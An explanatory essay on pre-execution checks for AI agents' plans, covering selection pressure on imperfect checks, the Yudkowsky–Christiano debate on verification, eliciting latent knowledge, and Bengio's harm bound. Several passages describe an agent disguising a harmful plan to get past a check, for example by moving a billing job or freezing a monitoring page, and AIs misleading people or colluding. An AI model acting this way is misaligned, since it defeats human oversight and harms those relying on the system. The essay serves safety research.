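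When the harmful plans do score highest, a second check helps less than one might expect. Suppose it also misses 5% of harmful plans, independently of the first check. Each harmful plan then has a 0.25% chance of passing both, and the chance that at least one of the 100 gets through is

1 − 0.9975¹⁰⁰ ≈ 22%.

To bring this down to 1%, the two checks together could miss only about one harmful plan in 10,000. If both checks use the same language model, their mistakes are also unlikely to be independent. The agent's mistakes may overlap with the check's too if the predictor and the agent share a model, as they do in the main test by Zhao and colleagues.

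### Search without intent, and plans meant to look harmless

A search can find the check's mistakes even if nobody intends it to. Suppose the check gives each plan a risk score between 0 and 1 and blocks any plan that scores above 0.2. Suppose also that every plan in a batch has a true risk of 0.5 and that the check's scores vary randomly around that value with a standard deviation of 0.1. A single plan has only about a 0.13% chance of scoring below 0.2. But among 10,000 such plans, the lowest score will be around 0.11, and about 13 plans will pass even though they are as dangerous as the rest.

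If the error is random, running the check again on the chosen plan will probably expose it, because the new score should be close to 0.5. Repeating the check won't expose a consistent error. For example, a world model with no information about the audit will give the log deletion the same low score each time.

An agent could also design a plan to look harmless, without needing thousands of drafts. Suppose it is trying to get the logs deleted and has learned that the check looks for programs in the server's scheduler. It could first move the billing job to another machine, giving a plausible reason, and then propose the deletion. The check would find no job on the server that reads the logs.

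Limiting the number of drafts makes it less likely that a bad plan will pass by accident, but does little against an agent that already knows what the check misses. The 5% miss rate is also a poor guide to how often such an agent would succeed. Engineers would normally have measured that rate on plans not designed to fool the check, and an agent that understands the check could get bad plans past it far more often than one time in 20.

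### Yudkowsky's argument that people can't check a powerful AI's output

The calculations so far assume that the check catches most harmful plans. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in the essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people couldn't rely on inspecting the plans of a sufficiently powerful AI at all. Here, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means a system that is smarter than people in the area where they use it. He reasons that the consequences of its outputs depend on how the real world works, which nobody fully knows, so people "cannot inspect an AGI's output to determine whether the consequences will be good".

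Yudkowsky gives several reasons. A powerful AI considers options that people never think of. People would also want its help mainly because it has worked out things they don't know, so they can't trace the results of a plan that depends on those things. He compares this to showing the correct design of an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century. They could study it and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws nobody had discovered yet. Finally, an AI that understands its situation can choose its visible behaviour to mislead people, including about how capable it is.

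Yudkowsky has very large actions in mind. He thinks that somebody will eventually have to use an AGI to stop others from building a dangerous one, and that any plan powerful enough to do this would be too complex for people to check. If such a plan goes wrong, he expects it to kill everyone, so nobody could learn from the mistake and try again. He thinks people could solve the problem in principle, given a hundred years and unlimited retries.

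The argument is much weaker for the log server. An administrator can understand each of the agent's commands, look up which programs read the logs, and try the deletion on a copy. People can also limit a plan's consequences without foreseeing them all. If an agent runs a script on a machine that has a full backup and no network connection, the administrator doesn't have to understand the script to know that it can't delete anything on other machines. But this protection isn't available for a plan whose whole purpose is to change the outside world.

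### Is judging a plan easier than making one?

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano called Yudkowsky's claim that people couldn't verify such plans "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He thought it didn't fit practical experience in research and development, where "verification is much, much easier than generation" in virtually every field.

For example, finding a set of files whose sizes add up to exactly 40 GB may take a long search, but anyone can check a proposed set by adding up the sizes. Verifying that no program needs those files is harder, because the administrator has to rule out every program. If the server runs 500 programs and each takes five minutes to examine, the job takes about 42 hours.

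Other AIs could make this easier. Christiano suggests training AIs to raise compelling objections to one another's proposals. If a second AI objects that the billing job reads the logs, the administrator can confirm this in five minutes. This helps only if the second AI finds the problem and reports it. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent AIs to cooperate with each other instead of with people. Christiano replies that the method doesn't have to rely on the AIs' goals, because training can keep selecting systems that compete well at finding flaws.

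John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks people often fail to verify work because they don't know what to look for. His examples in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) are ordinary things in his house, such as his keyboard and refrigerator. He believes that if he researched any one of them thoroughly, he would usually find faults that make his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. Buyers don't notice these faults, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them.

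Two of his other examples are closer to checking an AI's plan. In one, someone who pays a contractor to write part of an app may be unable to tell whether the code has security holes. Software can in principle prove that code does what its buyer wants, but writing down exactly what the buyer wants can take as much work as writing the code. In the other, 100 workers each make one part of an expensive product that fails if any part is wrong. When the product fails, a worker may not be able to find out whether their own part was good.

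Wentworth expects the same trouble when people ask AIs to do alignment research for them. He thinks the results would have important flaws where nobody thought to look. He still gives this kind of delegation a real chance of succeeding, but he doesn't expect it to work in most cases.

One commenter on Wentworth's article objected that a buyer doesn't need the best possible refrigerator, only one that is worth its price. That works for refrigerators, but a plan with a hidden disaster isn't worth having, whatever its other benefits. Another commenter supported Wentworth, explaining that checking can be harder than doing the work because people who write their own plan can keep to methods they understand, while a reviewer has to deal with whatever somebody else submits. A third observed that a reviewer can send back anything confusing, so the dangerous plans are those the reviewer feels sure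 about but has misjudged.

Christiano and Wentworth could both be right about many plans. For example, checking a plan might take one hour when devising it took ten, but still miss one harmful plan in 20. Checking would then be much easier than planning, but not reliable enough if an agent is choosing the best of 10,000 plans.

| Kind of plan | Example | Whose argument fits best |
|---|---|---|
| People can measure the result soon and undo a mistake | Move files to free 40 GB, then run the billing job | Christiano's |
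| People understand each step, but the harm is somewhere they didn't look | Delete logs that auditors will need | Wentworth's |
| The plan relies on facts people don't know, and they can't undo its effects | Release a new organism that an AI designed | Yudkowsky's |

Christiano doesn't deny that plans of the last kind exist. A footnote in his essay lists difficulties he considers as serious as the ones Yudkowsky raises. One is that some bad actions may have no effects people can recognise for many years. Another is that an AI could tamper with sensors using facts people don't know, so they wouldn't discover the tampering even after examining the proposed action for a very long time.

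### When a predictor reports what people would believe

Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu examined sensor tampering in their 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report information that it uses to make predictions but doesn't include in its ordinary output.

In one thought experiment, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor takes a plan for operating the vault and predicts what the security cameras will show. Under some plans, a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of a camera. To predict the image correctly, the predictor may have to work out that the diamond is gone and the picture is there. But the image it predicts shows a diamond, so a person who sees only the image will approve the plan.

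The obvious remedy is to ask the predictor whether the diamond is still in the vault. Researchers could train a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions about them, using cases where people had already recorded the answers. The reporter could do well on those cases either by reporting what is true according to the predictor, or by working out what a person would conclude from the cameras and reporting that.

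Suppose people label 1,000 cases and the cameras fool them in 10.

| What the reporter gives as its answer | Matches the 990 correct labels | Matches the 10 wrong labels | Training score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is true | 990 | 0 | 99% |
| What a person would conclude | 990 | 10 | 100% |

Training therefore favours the reporter that copies people's mistakes. If the researchers find and remove the 10 wrong labels, both reporters score 100%, so training no longer favours either one. The two give different answers only when the cameras would fool people, which is when people need the reporter most.

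Christiano's footnote gives two reasons why a model might learn the wrong method even from perfect labels. First, a model that predicts the world well probably already includes a model of how people think, and training could reuse it. Second, if the model represents the world in terms very unlike human concepts, learning what a person would say may be easier than translating the model's calculations into human terms.

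On the log server, a monitoring page takes the place of the cameras. Suppose a plan deletes the logs and also stops the program that updates the page, so the page still shows "billing OK" from the day before. If an administrator asks whether billing will work, a reporter that has learned to give the answers people would have written down will say yes, because someone reading the page would think so. The reporter gives this answer without trying to deceive anyone.

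The problem gets worse when an agent searches for plans that get good reports. This kind of reporter gives a good report both for a plan that keeps billing working and for one that freezes the monitoring page, so the agent will tend to freeze the page if that is easier.

The company could use a better measurement, such as the number of customers who confirm that they received an invoice. This would expose the frozen page and make the labels more accurate, but a plan could also interfere with the confirmations. Christiano notes that most known training methods seem to go no further than questions people could answer with much more computing power. Such methods would cover billing, which people can investigate, but perhaps not an action whose harm people could never discover by investigating.

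### A separate questioner that answers yes or no

Yudkowsky proposed one remedy in his notes on corrigibility, a term for an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. The part of the AI that makes plans should consider only a short period, such as one day. A separate part should check whether the finished plan has any effects over a much longer period, such as a year, and output only yes or no. A yes triggers a warning, and the planner never uses the results to improve its plans. Yudkowsky would allow the checker to be somewhat more capable than the planner, because it can only raise the warning.

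As with MONA, the planner has no reason to arrange things for later, because it considers only one day. It can still cause harm on day 60 by accident, as with the log deletion, and the questioner is there to catch such accidents.

A short answer also gives the planner less information if the planner somehow sees it. In principle, 14 yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one plan among 10,000, because 2¹⁴ is 16,384. A warning that names the billing job and its settings file could give the planner just as much information in one sentence. But leaving out that sentence also deprives an honest agent of information it would have used to find a safer plan. The company could instead send the explanation to the administrator, who would decide how much to tell the agent.

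Nearly every action has some effect within a year, so the questioner needs a rule for which effects count, or it will always answer yes. If people trained it on their own judgements, it may report what they would conclude instead of what is true. It will also miss some harmful plans, and the planner can choose one of these because it scores well on the task, even if the planner never sees the questioner's answers.

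### Keeping the check's answers out of the search

The chance that a harmful plan passes depends heavily on how many plans the agent can propose. Suppose again that the 100 harmful plans score highest, and that the check independently misses each one with a probability of 5%. The agent proposes its highest-scoring plan first. If the check blocks that plan, the agent proposes the next highest, and continues until a plan passes or it reaches a limit on attempts.

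| Proposals allowed | A harmful plan runs | No plan runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 3 | 14% | 86% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 0.6% |

The check works as well as its miss rate suggests when the agent makes only one proposal, but it is almost useless when the agent makes 100. So if a guardrail sends blocked plans back to the agent, the retry limit is an important safety setting as well as a way to save computation. A company that allows only one proposal will often be left with a full disk and need a person to decide what to do.

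The check's results can also influence the planner more slowly. An agent with a memory may remember what the check blocked in earlier runs. Engineers may keep whichever version of an agent sets off the fewest warnings, or train the agent on runs that passed. Yudkowsky writes in MIRI's edition of his essay that training an AI against a detector of dangerous thoughts partly makes its thoughts safer and partly makes unsafe thoughts harder to detect. The same should be true of plans, since a harmless plan and a well-disguised harmful one both avoid the warning.

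One compromise is to use two checks. The agent gets full explanations from the first and can revise its plan as often as the limit allows. Engineers run the second only on the final plan and never use its results for feedback or training. This keeps most of the benefit of feedback and lets engineers measure the effect of choosing plans that pass the first check. Suppose the second check flags 1% of the plans that passed the first when an agent wrote one draft, but 8% when the agent wrote 50. The extra drafts then probably gave the agent more chances to produce a bad plan that the first check missed.

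The second check has to stay separate from the agent, which is difficult. If engineers change the agent each time the second check flags a plan, they gradually train it to pass that check too. An agent that knows how the second check works could also predict its results without seeing any. If the agent and the check use the same language model, the agent might only need to rate the plan's risk itself.

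### A bound on the probability of harm

In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a check that doesn't depend on a single world model. It considers many hypotheses about how the world works, each with a probability based on the evidence so far. For every hypothesis that is still plausible, it calculates how likely the action is to cause harm, and then it uses the worst result:

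bound(*a*) = max P(harm | *a*, *h*), over all plausible hypotheses *h*.

If the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, the real probability of harm can't be higher than this bound. The check blocks any action whose bound exceeds a chosen limit.

Here is a version for the log server, with a limit of 10%:

| Hypothesis | Probability given the evidence | Chance of harm from deleting the logs | Chance of harm from deleting a cache |
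|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody needs the logs | 0.90 | 1% | 1% |
| Auditors need the logs | 0.08 | 60% | 1% |
| Auditors and billing need the logs | 0.02 | 99% | 2% |
| Average, weighted by probability | | 7.7% | 1.0% |
| Bound | | 99% | 2% |

A check that used the average would allow both deletions. The bound blocks deleting the logs but allows deleting the cache.

The check also needs a rule for which hypotheses count as plausible. One option is to keep every hypothesis with a probability of at least 0.01. If the true hypothesis is on the list and started with a probability of at least 0.20, this rule has at least a 95% chance of never dropping it. For its probability to fall below 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01, the evidence would have to favour the wrong hypotheses by about 20 to 1, and a result from probability theory shows that the chance of this ever happening is at most 1 in 20. This is true however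 much evidence comes in, and even if the agent's own actions affect which evidence that is.

This answers the selection problem. An ordinary check with a 5% miss rate has a separate chance of missing each harmful plan, so a search through many plans will probably find one that it misses. Here the 5% applies once, to the whole list of hypotheses. As long as the true hypothesis stays on the list, the bound holds for all 10,000 plans, and the agent can't find an exception by searching longer. The agent can still choose a plan with an actual 9% chance of harm, so the limit has to depend on how much damage could follow.

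The guarantee depends on conditions that are hard to meet. If no hypothesis includes auditors, the check may approve the log deletion with a low bound and a convincing calculation. Adding more hypotheses makes it more likely that the true one is included, but each then starts with a smaller probability. If the true hypothesis starts at one in a million, the check has to keep every hypothesis with a probability of at least one in 20 million. Those will probably include some strange hypothesis under which even deleting a cache is a disaster, so the check will block almost everything.

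Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a realistic world model either, so a neural network would have to estimate them and search for the worst plausible hypothesis. Its estimates would contain errors, and an agent comparing thousands of plans could find those errors, as it could with any other check. People also have to define harm. If they define it by what the monitoring page shows, a plan that freezes the page counts as harmless under every hypothesis.

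Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop a predictor along these lines, which he calls Scientist AI. It is supposed to have no goals of its own. It would produce theories that explain what people have observed, and answer questions with probabilities that reflect how uncertain those theories are. One intended use is to block another AI's action when the probability of harm is too high.

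Scientist AI is also meant to explain why people say what they say, instead of imitating them. This could help with the reporting problem, because "an administrator will say that billing works" and "billing works" would be two claims with separate probabilities. If the monitoring page is frozen, the first probability should be high and the second low. Researchers can test whether the predictor gets this right when somebody can count the invoices. Testing its predictions about harms that people cannot observe is much harder.
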